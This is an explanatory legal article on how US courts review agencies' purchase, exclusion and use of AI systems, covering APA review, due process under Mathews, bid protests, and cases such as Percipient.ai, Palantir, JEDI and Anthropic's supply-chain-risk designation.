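# How US courts review government decisions to buy, blacklist and use AI

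## What do courts review when an agency buys or uses AI?

US government agencies buy artificial intelligence (AI) systems from private companies, sometimes bar a company from supplying them, and use AI when making decisions about people, such as who keeps a welfare benefit. A company or person harmed by such a decision can often ask a court to examine it, which is called judicial review. Congress and the courts made nearly all of the relevant law before companies sold language models. The main statute dates from 1946, and the leading cases concern seatbelts, disability payments and endangered fish.

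### Buying, excluding, and deciding about people

When an agency chooses one AI supplier over another, any challenge usually comes from the losing company. It can file a bid protest, which challenges how the agency ran the competition. The company is seeking a single contract or a fair chance to win one. It can file with the agency itself, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), or the Court of Federal Claims. The GAO is a congressional watchdog that can only recommend a remedy, while the Court of Federal Claims is a specialized court that can order one.

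Exclusion does more damage because the supplier loses work it has not yet bid for, and other contractors may have to remove its technology from their own products. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounted that the AI company Anthropic, which the Pentagon labeled a supply chain risk in early 2026, feared losing several billion dollars of that year's revenue. An excluded company can argue that the agency had no power to bar it, gave no good reason, or never let it answer the accusation. Where it sues depends on the statute. Challenges to the Pentagon's own exclusion power, Section 3252, go to a federal district court, the ordinary trial court, while challenges to a similar power that agency heads hold under Section 4713 go only to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

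Someone who loses food assistance after a computer match had no part in the agency's purchase of the system. Their complaint is that the government took away their benefits without explaining why or hearing their side. The usual claim is a breach of procedural due process, the constitutional right to notice and a chance to respond when the government takes away liberty or property. State agencies run much of the American benefits system, and due process binds them as well as federal agencies, while the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 covers only federal ones.

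A ruling on one of these decisions settles little about the others. An agency can follow every rule when it buys an AI system and then use the system in a way that cheats the people it serves. It can also unfairly deny a company a contract and choose a rival whose product works well.

### Getting into court under the APA

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) is the general statute for challenging federal agency actions. Under section 706 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code, a court must set aside agency action that violates the Constitution, exceeds the agency's statutory authority, skips a required procedure, or is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion." In 1976 Congress removed the government's main defense against such suits, sovereign immunity, which bars people from suing the government without its consent. If Congress has assigned a type of decision to a particular court, the challenger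 generally has to go there. Otherwise, the challenger can file an ordinary civil suit.

Bolinder (2026) argues that a court must decide for itself whether the agency had legal authority before it considers the quality of the agency's reasons. If no statute permits an exclusion, a careful explanation does not make it lawful.

Congress can bar courts from reviewing a type of decision under the APA. On June 25, 2026, the Supreme Court held that Congress had done so for decisions to end temporary protected status, which shields people from deportation to countries in crisis. The law firm Dorsey (2026) reports that the justices still considered the Haitian plaintiffs' constitutional claim but thought it unlikely to succeed. *Supreme Court Emphasizes That Threshold Questions Can Reshape Regulatory Litigation* (National Law Review, 2026) advises businesses to ask first whether a court will review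 the agency's reasoning at all. An AI supplier would face the same obstacle if Congress wrote a similar bar into a procurement statute.

A more routine hurdle is that, under the APA, a court can generally review only "final agency action." The Supreme Court set the modern test for finality in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997). Ranchers and irrigation districts had challenged a federal wildlife agency's opinion that reservoirs should stay above a minimum level to protect endangered fish, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (ELR) summary of the case. The test has two conditions, which Hickman (2023) quotes. The action must complete the agency's decision-making, so that it is not "merely tentative or interlocutory," and it must determine someone's rights or obligations or carry legal consequences.

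An order barring a vendor would pass that test, but a shortlist of vendors or a memo proposing to try out a chatbot normally would not. A fraud score is harder to classify. If an official must review the score before the agency acts, the person it concerns probably has to wait for the official's decision to sue, even if officials nearly always agree with the score. When the court reviews that decision, section 704 of the APA allows it to review the score as well.

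Judges apply the finality test pragmatically, and an agency cannot avoid review by acting informally. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited a 2003 case in which the D.C. Circuit reviewed a policy that the Environmental Protection Agency had announced in a press release. But outcomes are not fully predictable. The Congressional Research Service explains that before *Bennett*, the Supreme Court looked for a direct and immediate effect on a business's daily operations, and that lower courts have applied the test differently because of the Court's language since then.

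### The administrative record

A court reviewing an agency decision under the APA normally reads the administrative record instead of holding a trial. The record is the material the agency had before it when it decided, and the court asks whether that material permitted the decision. For an AI purchase, the record might include the vendors' proposals, test results, emails about security and an official's memo explaining the choice. The court reviews the whole record, so the agency cannot hand over only the pages that help its case. The court generally does not consider later material, such as a study by independent researchers that finds serious flaws in the winning model but is published three months after the award, or a better justification that the agency's lawyers devise once the suit begins.

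There are exceptions, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California relied on several in the Anthropic case. A company may bring in outside evidence if it makes a constitutional claim, and so may a challenger who has shown bad faith. The standard example of bad faith is pretext, when the agency's stated reason is not the real one. A judge may also accept background material that explains the technology, but only to understand the agency's analysis, not to decide whether the agency was right. This last exception could matter a good deal for AI, because an agency's file may contain nothing on how a model works or who can alter it, and a judge can hardly tell whether a stated risk makes sense without that information.

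### Four ways to be arbitrary

Courts decide most disputes about an agency's reasons by applying a test that Justice White set out for the Supreme Court in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm* (1983). Federal regulators had ordered carmakers to install airbags or automatic seatbelts. In 1981 they canceled the order because manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of new cars and owners could easily detach most of them. The Court held that the regulators had not adequately explained dropping the whole requirement. They may have been right that detachable belts would save few lives, but they had not considered requiring airbags instead.

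White wrote that an agency must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made." He then listed four ways an agency can fail to do this, which a hypothetical purchase can illustrate. Suppose a federal agency that lends money to farmers wants software to flag suspicious loan applications for its investigators. Congress has told the agency to judge such software on accuracy, cost and security. Two companies, Northgate and Calder, compete, and Northgate wins.

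An agency acts arbitrarily if it relies on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider. For example, the official in charge might prefer Northgate because its chief executive had praised the administration's farm policy. Calder would have to find evidence of this in the record, or enough signs of pretext to persuade the judge to consider evidence outside it.

An agency also loses if it entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem. Suppose a quarter of the applications are in Spanish, and nobody at the agency asked how either product handled Spanish. The agency could have concluded that the difference between the products was small, but it had to consider the question.

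Courts also look for explanations that run counter to the evidence. In the award memo, the official praises Northgate for raising few false alarms, yet in the agency's own trial Northgate wrongly flagged 9% of honest applicants, compared with 4% for Calder. The agency may have had a reason to discount the trial, perhaps a small sample, but it needed to give that reason when it made the award.

White's remaining category covers reasoning so implausible that neither a difference in view nor agency expertise could explain it. The agency's reasoning would fit this category if it rejected Calder because the language model underneath its product was too unpredictable for government work, even though Northgate's product runs on the same model. Such clear cases will be rare, because judges hesitate to call a technical judgment absurd and experts often disagree about AI.

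In another version of this example, Calder does better in the trial, but Northgate costs half as much and runs on the agency's own servers, and the official writes a page explaining why those advantages outweigh a few points of accuracy for this job. A judge must uphold that choice even if they think it is a poor one. White described the review as narrow, and said a court should uphold even a decision "of less than ideal clarity" if it can reasonably follow the agency's path. The Daily Journal article *Can the Administrative Procedure Act limit rapid executive policy change* says the law does not require the best policy, only one that the agency has explained and logically justified. The same applies to software, so a court applying this test does not decide which model the government should have bought.

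Pierce (2026) nevertheless calls *State Farm* a demanding version of the duty to give reasons, which is right about the explanation an agency must give. Justice Rehnquist, joined by three other justices in partial dissent, would have required somewhat less. He thought a change of administration could justify an agency in reappraising its programs. On that view, an agency could legitimately change suppliers because a new president was more willing to accept AI risk, provided the agency stayed within its statute.

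Agencies can win these cases even against detailed complaints. In a recent case that the Federalist Society summarizes, e-cigarette makers complained that the Food and Drug Administration had changed its requirements without notice and refused to consider their marketing plans. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the agency had not acted arbitrarily. A challenger who proves an error can still lose if the error did no harm. Judges also tend to give agencies even more leeway when they invoke national security.

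### What procedure a person is owed

Someone who loses a benefit because of a computer's output may challenge how the agency stopped the payments, not why it bought the system. To decide what the agency had to do before stopping them, courts weigh the factors in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Eldridge, a disabled worker, had received disability payments since 1968. In 1972 a state agency read his questionnaire and reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and tentatively concluded that he was no longer disabled. It sent him its reasons, considered his written reply and found against him, and his payments ended. He could have a full hearing afterwards, but he argued that the Constitution entitled him to one first.

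The Court considered three factors: the private interest at stake; the risk that the existing procedure would wrongly deprive people of it, along with the probable value of extra safeguards; and the government's interest, including cost and administrative burden. It ruled against Eldridge. Because disability payments did not depend on poverty, the Court expected a wrongful cut to do less harm than a wrongful cut to welfare, which *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) had barred without a prior hearing. The Court also considered doctors' written reports fairly reliable, noted that recipients could respond to the evidence before the cut, and expected hearings on demand for everyone to be expensive. Justice Brennan, dissenting, called the assumption of limited harm speculative. He noted that a lender had foreclosed on the Eldridges' home and that the couple and their children were sleeping in one bed.

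In a hypothetical case, a state agency uses software to compare its food-assistance rolls with payroll records. The software attributes one Maria Lopez's wages to another Maria Lopez, whose payments stop on the first of the month. In its letter, the agency tells her only that her income exceeds the limit. She can appeal, but a decision takes four months.

Her interest is close to that of the welfare recipients in *Goldberg*. The program is for people who cannot otherwise buy enough food, and back payments in four months would not help her buy groceries now.

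The risk of error is harder to establish. The Court in *Mathews* looked to the general run of cases, not rare exceptions, so Lopez's lawyer has to find out how often the matching goes wrong overall. The two sides will then argue over whether to measure errors against all terminations or only those appealed. Suppose the software led the agency to end payments to 100,000 people in a year, of whom 4,000 appealed and 2,000 won. The agency will cite an error rate of 2%, and Lopez's lawyer one of 50%. The parties in *Mathews* had a similar dispute, with figures from 3.3% to 58.6%, and the Court treated the numbers as relevant but not controlling. The 2% figure also assumes that the software was right about everyone who did not appeal, which is doubtful when the letter gave people so little to dispute. The value of a better letter is easier to show. If the agency had named the employer and the wages,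 Lopez could have cleared up the mistake with a phone call.

The state has a real interest in not paying people who do not qualify. Naming the employer costs almost nothing. Waiting two weeks for a reply costs two weeks of payments to people who turn out to be ineligible, and a full hearing for all 100,000 would cost far more. On these facts a court would very likely require specific notice and a chance to reply before the payments stop, and *Goldberg* would support a full hearing for those who ask for one. The state could keep the software, even if it is mediocre, because due process entitles Lopez to know the case against her and to answer it, and a good letter would let her do both.

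The main routes into court, with the test that applies in each, are these:

| Decision | Who challenges it | Where | Legal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an AI supplier | A losing bidder | The agency, GAO or the Court of Federal Claims | Whether the agency followed procurement law and chose rationally |
| Excluding a supplier under Section 3252 | The excluded company | Federal district court | The APA grounds, plus constitutional claims |
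| Excluding a supplier under Section 4713 | The excluded company | D.C. Circuit | Similar grounds, on a petition for review |
| Using AI to decide about a person | The person who loses the benefit or right | Usually a federal court, often after an appeal inside the agency | The *Mathews* factors, and the APA as well if the agency is federal |

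## Which AI contracts can be challenged, and by whom?

Calder, the hypothetical losing bidder in the farm-loan example, would have little trouble getting a court to hear its challenge, because it competed for an ordinary contract and came second. Many real AI suppliers would find it harder. Some never bid on the main contract because they make only one component of what the agency wants. In other cases, the agency buys through an order under an existing contract or uses a type of agreement that most procurement law doesn't cover.

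For much of American history, even Calder would have had no remedy. In 1940 the Supreme Court said government buying was a matter for the executive branch, free from "vexatious and dilatory restraints" by would-be sellers. *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2025) recounts how Congress and the courts gradually opened four forums outside the buying agency, each with its own rules. Congress simplified this in 1996 by amending the Tucker Act, the statute under which the Court of Federal Claims hears claims against the United States. Since January 2001 that court has been the only one to hear bid protests, with GAO as an alternative outside the courts.

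### Forums, deadlines and interested parties

| Forum | Deadline | Effect on the contract | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency | Before proposals are due, for complaints about the terms; otherwise 10 days after the company learned, or should have learned, of the problem | The agency normally pauses if the protest arrives within 10 days of the award | The agency reviews its own decision, usually aiming for 35 days |
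| GAO | The same, except that the 10 days can run from a required debriefing, where the agency explains its choice | Work normally stops if GAO notifies the agency within 10 days of the award, or 5 days of the debriefing date offered | A recommendation within 100 days |
| Court of Federal Claims | No short fixed deadline, but a bidder must raise obvious flaws in the terms before bidding closes | Work continues unless the agency agrees to wait or a judge stops it | A binding order |

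The automatic pause makes GAO attractive, although an agency can override it for urgent reasons. A company that loses at GAO can still go to the court.

In either place, the protester must be an "interested party," meaning that it has bid or is in a position to bid, and has a direct economic interest in who gets the contract. Under the court's tests, as summarized in *Telesto Group, LLC v. United States* (Hertling, 2025), a company protesting after an award must show that it had a "substantial chance" of winning without the agency's error. A company that objects to the terms before bidding needs to show only a "non-trivial competitive injury." Calder would meet the post-award test as runner-up, but a company that came fifth would usually have to show that something was wrong with the bids ranked second to fourth as well.

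### Percipient.ai and the missing bid

The leading case on interested parties involves AI. Percipient.ai sells Mirage, a computer vision product that can search video and photographs to find, for example, who was at a particular place and when. In 2020 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), a Pentagon agency that analyzes imagery, invited bids for a project called SAFFIRE, which Law360's *Percipient.ai, Inc. v. US* puts at $376.4 million. NGA wanted a single contractor to build a repository for its data and supply computer vision. Percipient could do only the computer vision, so it did not bid. According to Percipient's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (Clement, Hume and Kaplan, 2025), an NGA analyst had called the design "plug and play" and said that Mirage might become part of it.

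NGA awarded the contract to CACI, a large defense contractor, in January 2021 and ordered a computer vision system from it at the same time. A 1994 law requires defense agencies to use commercial products "to the maximum extent practicable," and to make their main contractors do the same. Percipient relied on that law when it asked NGA to evaluate Mirage. NGA referred Percipient to CACI, and when talks between the two companies stalled, NGA ran some tests itself.

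The two sides disagree about what the evaluations showed. Clement and colleagues quote an NGA assessment that Mirage met all the agency's "analytic transformation requirements," and say that CACI never did the market research the law requires. Sauer and colleagues say CACI evaluated Mirage and found it inferior to technology NGA already had. No court has decided who is right, because the litigation never got past the question of whether Percipient could sue.

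Percipient sued in January 2023. The trial judge first let the case proceed, reasoning that the preference for commercial products would be "illusory" if their makers could not enforce it. A month later he dismissed the case under the bar on task order protests. In June 2024 a panel of the Federal Circuit, which hears all appeals from the Court of Federal Claims, reversed the dismissal by two votes to one. The panel said that a company challenging only a breach of procurement law, not the award itself, could sue without having bid, as long as there was a substantial chance that the agency would have acquired the company's product if it had obeyed the law.

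The full Federal Circuit then withdrew the panel's ruling, and on August 28, 2025 it ruled against Percipient, seven to four. The judges disagreed about a sentence of the Tucker Act that allows an interested party to object to a solicitation, an award, or "any alleged violation of statute or regulation in connection with a procurement." Judge Hughes, for the majority, wrote that "interested party" appears once in the sentence and so has one meaning. Congress had taken the phrase from procurement statutes that defined it as an actual or prospective bidder, and had twice considered and rejected letting subcontractors protest under those statutes.

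Judge Stoll replied in dissent that whether a party is interested depends on what it is interested in. The older definition covered solicitations and contracts, so in her view it could not be applied to the broader category of legal violations. She also objected that the decision effectively prevents courts from reviewing whether an agency has complied with the duty Percipient invoked, because that duty begins after the agency has chosen its main contractor.

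The majority makes the stronger historical argument, but its answer to the enforcement problem is weak. It suggested that main contractors could bring protests, or that small suppliers could bid jointly. But a main contractor that wants to build its own software has no reason to sue over an agency's failure to stop it from doing so, and a supplier would have to join a bid before it knew that the agency was going to ignore the law. The majority left open whether a supplier like Percipient could bring an APA claim in a federal district court.

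The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on January 12, 2026, according to SCOTUSblog's *Percipient.ai, Inc. v. United States*. The denial leaves the ruling in force but does not endorse its reasoning. A month earlier, Congress had expanded agencies' duties to ensure that contractors consider commercial products after an award, but the suppliers those duties would help most cannot enforce them through a protest.

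Some companies can bring a challenge if they act early enough. Palantir, another software maker, challenged an Army solicitation under the same 1994 law and won in the Federal Circuit in 2018, because the Army had not properly considered whether a commercial product would meet its needs. The Army then tested Palantir's software and bought it. But Palantir could have entered the competition whose terms it was protesting. To be in the same position, an AI company that makes one component has to find bidding partners while the competition is still open.

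### Orders too small to protest

The rule that first defeated Percipient's case affects many other purchases. Agencies often sign an umbrella contract that sets general terms and a maximum value, then issue task orders for particular pieces of work, as happened with SAFFIRE. Congress has barred most protests over the issuing of these orders so that agencies do not face new litigation each time they use a contract they have already awarded.

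According to PubKGroup, a publisher of procurement news, a company can protest a defense order only if the order goes beyond the scope, period or maximum value of the umbrella contract, or is worth more than $35 million. That threshold was $25 million until late 2024. The threshold for civilian agencies' orders is $10 million. Protests that depend on an order's value can go only to GAO.

GAO looks at the price actually awarded when it decides whether an order is above $35 million. In one case, a company called Integral argued that the Army had dropped some labor categories from an order without letting bidders revise their offers, and that the order would otherwise have passed $35 million. The awardee's original proposal had been above that figure, but GAO dismissed the protest because the Army had awarded the order at $28,551,706.

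The law firm PilieroMazza's *Loser Pays* reports that in July 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the government's shared purchasing, asked Congress to raise the civilian threshold to $35 million as well. The new threshold would also cover orders under the GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a set of standing contracts that agencies use for many routine purchases. The losing bidder for a $20 million order of AI software can now usually protest if the buyer is the Department of Agriculture but not if it is the Army, and under the proposal it could not protest in either case.

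It is less clear how the bar applies to decisions made after an order is in place. The 2024 panel held that Percipient could avoid the bar because the company was objecting to what NGA did under the order, not to the order itself. The full court withdrew that ruling without replacing it. In a September 2025 case summarized by the law firm Pillsbury, the State Department had assigned helicopter maintenance to a company under an existing order, and a rival complained that there had been no competition. The Court of Federal Claims found that it had no jurisdiction. A rival could face the same problem if an agency added an AI tool to work already under way.

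### Other transaction agreements

An other transaction agreement is a flexible contract that most procurement law does not cover. Congress created it for NASA in 1958 and let the Pentagon use it for research in 1989 and for prototypes in 1994. To use one for a prototype, the Pentagon must meet one of several conditions, such as significant participation by a company that is not a traditional defense contractor. Their use grew from 496 agreements worth $2.2 billion in fiscal 2017 to 4,391 worth $10.7 billion in fiscal 2022 (Bonilla 2025, *Raytheon Company v. United States*). Nearly two-thirds of the 2022 awards involved or allowed for a later production contract.

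GAO will consider whether an agency was entitled to use an other transaction agreement (OTA), but not whether it picked the right company. *Seeking Connection (to a Procurement or Proposed Procurement)* (Solosky and McCarty, 2025) describes the first kind of review as a narrow exception for protests made before an award. PubKGroup's *You May Think You Have a Moral Obligation to Protest OTA Award* describes a case in which GAO could not hear a protester's complaint about an award. The protester had suspected this but felt obliged to try.

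The narrow question can still matter a great deal. In 2018 Oracle protested an Army production agreement with REAN Cloud, a small company that had built a prototype for moving military computer systems to the cloud. The agreement's ceiling was $950 million, which the Pentagon later cut to $65 million. Oracle had not competed for the prototype, but GAO accepted it as an interested party because the Army's original notice had not reasonably described what the Army later bought. The statute allowed the Army to move to production without a new competition only if the prototype agreement had provided for it and REAN had completed the prototype. GAO found that neither condition was met and recommended that the Army end the agreement.

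Complaints about the choice of company have to go to court, and judges have disagreed about which one. In 2019 SpaceX challenged Air Force funding for its rivals' rockets. A judge of the Court of Federal Claims ruled that the Air Force was helping to develop a commercial market and was not yet buying anything, and sent the case to a district court in California, where SpaceX lost. But a year later a district court in Arizona ruled that MD Helicopters' complaint about an Army prototype belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, because only companies in the prototype program could compete for the later contract. MD Helicopters, which GAO had already turned away, did not file again.

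After that, the Court of Federal Claims took a broader view. In 2021 it accepted a protest over seismic equipment for monitoring nuclear treaties. In 2022 it accepted one over a power unit for servicing helicopters because the Army might later buy 150 of the units, even though it had not committed to doing so. In a 2024 case about military vehicles, a judge suggested that some of these agreements are procurements in their own right.

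Two rulings in 2025 then differed. The Missile Defense Agency had dropped Raytheon from a program to develop an interceptor for hypersonic missiles and continued with Northrop Grumman. Judge Bonilla allowed Raytheon's protest, calling the court the "de facto forum" for disputes over other transactions. His test is whether the government intends to benefit directly by getting products or services.

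In June, Hertling took a narrower approach in a case about an Army project to combine five business software systems. Telesto, which the Army had eliminated, alleged that its rival Accenture had faked part of a demonstration. Hertling held that the court could review the Army's initial decision to use an other transaction, and that it would have jurisdiction again once the Army decided to award a production contract. Under his ruling, a company cannot challenge the agency's decisions in any forum during the prototype phase in between, which Solosky and McCarty quote him as calling "an effective jurisdictional blackout." He added that Telesto would have lost anyway, because the record showed no errors that affected the outcome.

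The difference matters because agencies eliminate most competitors during the prototype phase. Raytheon was still developing its interceptor when the agency dropped the company, so under Hertling's approach its protest would probably have failed. The court's judges do not bind one another, so a company's chances may depend on which judge gets its case. Arnold & Porter's *COFC Specifies Jurisdictional Blackout* (2025) quotes Hertling's admission that there was "no present definitive answer," and the Federal Circuit had not squarely resolved the question when he ruled.

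### The Pentagon's frontier AI agreements

The Pentagon's best-known AI purchases fall into this unsettled area. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office split $600 million equally among Anthropic, Google and xAI in July 2025, a month after a similar $200 million award to OpenAI. Anthropic described its award as a two-year prototype other transaction agreement with a $200 million ceiling, and the Pentagon described OpenAI's as the same type of agreement in its award notice. Google and xAI very probably have this type of agreement too, since the same office announced their awards alongside Anthropic's for the same amount.

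If another AI developer had applied, lost, and believed that the office had scored its model unfairly, GAO would not have heard its complaint. Under Bonilla's test, the Court of Federal Claims probably would have, because the Pentagon wanted the models for its own use. Under Hertling's test, the developer could have objected to the use of an other transaction, but probably not to the scoring.

A company that misses the prototype stage can also lose the larger sale. If the Pentagon chose its prototype suppliers competitively and a prototype succeeds, it can give its supplier a production contract without another competition. A developer that did not compete for a prototype in 2025 may therefore have nothing left to bid on. It could still argue, as Oracle did, that the Pentagon had not met the conditions for skipping a competition.

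### When an agency cancels a contract

Different rules apply to a supplier that loses an existing contract. Suppose the farm-lending agency cancels Northgate's three-year, $12 million contract after one year. Northgate would like a district judge to declare the cancellation unlawful under the APA and restore the contract. But the APA does not allow a remedy that another statute impliedly forbids, and courts have long read the Tucker Act to send claims based on a government contract to the Court of Federal Claims, which mostly awards money.

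The Supreme Court strengthened that reading with two emergency orders in 2025. In April, in *Department of Education v. California*, it voted 5–4 to suspend an order that required the government to keep paying teacher-training grants it had canceled. The majority thought the case probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims. In August, in *NIH v. American Public Health Association*, the Court took the same view of canceled medical research grants, but left in place the part of the ruling that struck down the policy behind the cancellations. Justice Barrett cast the deciding vote on both points. The orders were provisional and concerned grants, whose status as contracts is more open to argument than that of an agreement to buy software.

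Northgate may not recover much money. Federal contracts normally let an agency cancel for its own convenience. The agency then pays for the work done, with some profit on it, and for the cost of winding up, but not for the profit Northgate expected from the remaining two years. If the agency instead adopted a policy against all software built on a certain language model, Northgate could challenge the policy in a district court, though winning would not by itself restore the contract. Anthropic, which lost its own Pentagon agreement, sued over its exclusion.

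### The case for narrow access

The best reason to limit protests is that agencies need to buy things quickly and know when a purchase is settled. These needs are more pressing for AI, because a model can be out of date within months. Percipient's suit took three years, almost all of it spent deciding whether the company could sue. NGA's computer vision order was due to expire on January 30, 2026, 18 days after the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

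Wider access would also create many more possible plaintiffs. An AI system can combine a language model, cloud computing, labeled data and search software from different companies, and each company has competitors who might say that the main contractor should have used their product. Blank Rome's *Federal Circuit Clarifies "Interested Party" Status in Percipient.ai v. United States* notes that Judge Clevenger, who dissented on the 2024 panel, warned that thousands of subcontractors could end up in court.

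Congress has also tried to discourage weak protests. The 2026 defense authorization act lets the Pentagon withhold some payments from a company that holds the current contract and protests the award of the next one. According to *Govt Contracts Policies to Watch in 2026*, the company forfeits the money if GAO dismisses the protest as having no reasonable basis. Scott Flesch, a procurement lawyer quoted there, expects that companies may sue over the withheld payments.

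The argument for speed is persuasive against letting every component supplier sue while a contractor is trying to build something, but much less persuasive as a defense of the lack of review for prototype competitions. Those competitions involve few companies, all already known to the agency, and GAO decides ordinary protests within 100 days. Telesto sought a project that the Army expected to last until 2032, so the Army could have waited 100 days to find out whether the demonstration was fake.

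## How do bid protests test the choice of an AI supplier?

A company whose protest is heard must show that the agency broke procurement law, departed from its own stated rules, or judged the bids unreasonably, and that the mistake mattered to the outcome. Calder must show this about the farm-lending agency's decision even if its fraud-detection software is plainly superior to Northgate's.

### Reading the bids against the solicitation

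A solicitation is the document that describes what an agency wants and how it will choose. Suppose the farm-lending agency's solicitation ranks accuracy first, security second and price third. A panel notes the strengths and weaknesses of each bid under those headings, and a senior official then decides whether the better bid is worth any extra cost. Because bidders plan their products and prices around the announced ranking, the agency may not change it after seeing the bids. If the panel credited Northgate for a built-in chatbot that the solicitation did not hint at, Calder could protest that the agency had used an unstated criterion.

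The argument fails if the feature reasonably fits under an announced criterion, as AI features often will. In a 2026 protest to GAO, TechGlobal objected that an agency had treated a rival's planned use of an AI tool as a key advantage without listing AI among its criteria. But agencies usually score a broad criterion such as "technical approach," and they can normally reward a bidder under it for a better way of doing the work. A bidder that leaves its AI tools out of its proposal because nobody asked about them may therefore have no remedy.

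GAO reviews whether the agency's evaluation was reasonable and followed the solicitation, while the Court of Federal Claims applies the APA's arbitrary-and-capricious test. Neither scores the bids again. In April 2026, Judge Schwartz of that court described the explanation an agency must give as a "low bar," according to Bloomberg Tax's *Marine Corps' Logistics Cancellation Was Rational, Court Says* (2026). The Marine Corps had canceled a purchase worth more than $100 million after finding an ambiguity that might have favored the company already doing the work, and the judge accepted that reason.

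A protester who proves an error must still prove prejudice, meaning that it would have had a substantial chance of winning the contract without the error. Many good arguments fail on this requirement. In a 2025 case that Pillsbury summarizes, a company challenged a $128 million contract to run the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's emergency oil stock. The court agreed that the Department of Energy had used unstated criteria, which protesters rarely prove. The company still lost because the winner was too far ahead on the most important factor.

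### Palantir and the missing market research

Palantir's protest against the Army succeeded because the Army had skipped a step required by statute. In December 2015 the Army invited bids for the second version of its main system for processing intelligence and weather data from many kinds of sensors. It wanted one contractor to design, develop and integrate the system. Palantir already sold a data platform that it believed could do much of the job.

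The 1994 law on commercial products requires an agency to research the market before it asks for bids. The agency must then use that research to decide whether a commercial product would meet its needs as sold, whether the seller could modify it to do so, or whether the agency could reasonably relax its requirements to fit the product.

GAO denied Palantir's protest, finding that the Army had a reasonable basis for its approach. Palantir then sued in the Court of Federal Claims, where Judge Horn reached the opposite conclusion in *Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States* (2016). Palantir had repeatedly told the Army that commercial products could meet its needs. Yet according to Arnold & Porter (2018), the Army's research appeared to cover only ways of developing something new, as if it had already decided against buying a finished product. The judge also found no sign that the Army had considered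 modifying either the products or its requirements.

She barred the Army from going ahead until it complied with the law. The government argued on appeal that she had demanded more investigation than the statute requires. The Federal Circuit upheld her order in September 2018. The panel was unanimous, according to Crowell & Moring's *Litigation Forecast 2019*.

Neither court held that Palantir's software was good enough, or that the Army had to buy it. The Army could have done the research, explained why nothing on the market would work, and issued the same solicitation again. Instead, in 2018 it chose Palantir and Raytheon to compete using existing products, had soldiers try both, and picked Palantir in March 2019.

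The case is useful to an AI company complaining that an agency never looked at commercial models before paying a contractor to build one, but much less useful to a company whose product the agency examined and disliked. Judge Horn did not need to understand the software to see that the record contained no real inquiry into commercial products.

### Oracle and the JEDI cloud contract

The Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) contract, worth up to $10 billion over ten years, was meant to put much of the Pentagon's computing, including its AI work, on one company's cloud. Oracle protested in 2018, before the Pentagon had chosen a winner. After GAO denied the protest, Oracle went to the Court of Federal Claims, which found that the Pentagon had broken the law but ruled against Oracle.

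Congress generally forbids an agency to give a single company an ordering contract as large as JEDI unless a senior official makes one of several findings. A Pentagon official had found that JEDI would involve only services with prices fixed in the contract. Judge Bruggink ruled in 2019 that the finding was wrong, because the contract let the supplier add new services later at prices not yet set.

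However, one of the solicitation's pass-or-fail requirements was to have at least three data centers in the United States, at least 150 miles apart, that already met a federal cloud security standard. Oracle could not meet this requirement when bids were due. The judge found the requirement reasonable and concluded that the Pentagon would have kept it even if it had planned to hire several companies. Oracle would have been excluded either way, so the legal error had not harmed it. The Federal Circuit agreed in 2020.

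Oracle also complained about conflicts of interest. Several Pentagon employees who had worked on JEDI had ties to Amazon, the expected favorite. One had helped with the early planning while negotiating to return to Amazon, and had misled the Pentagon about why he was stepping aside. The Pentagon's contracting officer investigated and concluded that none of this had affected the terms of the competition. The courts were uncomfortable with the employees' conduct, but they asked only whether the contracting officer's conclusion was reasonable, and decided that it was.

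This part of the ruling is harder to defend than the part about data centers, because it lets an agency investigate itself and then has the court defer to its findings. The same approach would apply if an official who helped write the requirements for an AI purchase left to join one of the bidders.

### Amazon's claim of presidential interference

In October 2019 the Pentagon awarded the JEDI cloud contract to Microsoft, and Amazon sued the next month. Amazon said that the evaluators had made a series of errors in Microsoft's favor, and that only pressure from President Trump could explain them. Trump had often attacked Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and had said publicly that he would look closely at the contract. Amazon also cited a book by a former speechwriter to Defense Secretary Jim Mattis, which reported that Trump had told Mattis to keep Amazon from getting the contract.

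But Judge Campbell-Smith stopped work on the contract in February 2020 for a more technical reason. The solicitation had asked bidders to price a particular kind of readily accessible data storage, and she thought Amazon would probably prove that Microsoft had priced a different kind. The Pentagon asked the court to send the decision back so that it could reconsider, and chose Microsoft again that September.

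Meanwhile, the Pentagon's inspector general had looked into the claim of interference and found no sign that anyone had pressured the evaluators. But the office could not rule out White House influence because officials had declined to answer questions about their communications with the White House.

The government and Microsoft asked the judge to dismiss the interference claim, arguing that Amazon had known about Trump's remarks before the award and should have complained then. She refused in April 2021. Amazon could then have sought internal documents and testimony, and the dispute might have lasted years longer. On July 6 the Pentagon canceled the contract, saying it no longer met the department's needs. It later divided a replacement worth up to $9 billion among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

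No court decided whether Trump had interfered. Pretext is difficult to prove in a bid protest because the evaluators' file will normally contain only proper reasons, and the people who know about any pressure do not work on the evaluation. Amazon halted the contract in less than three months with an argument about storage prices, but after 20 months its claim of interference had only survived a motion to dismiss. An AI company that suspects political favoritism would be wise to look for an ordinary scoring error as well.

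### When the agency uses AI to score the bids

Recent protests about AI have often concerned the tools evaluators use rather than the product being bought. An agency may use a language model to summarize long proposals or check them against the requirements. The danger is that nobody notices made-up information in the model's output.

TRAX International says this happened to it. The Army rejected its bid to provide support services at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico and chose Southwest Range Services, at roughly $450 million. GAO denied TRAX's protest in *TRAX International Corporation* (2026). It accepted that the Army had wrongly recorded one weakness in TRAX's proposal but, according to Tully Rinckey, called this a "harmless error" that had not hurt the company's chances of winning.

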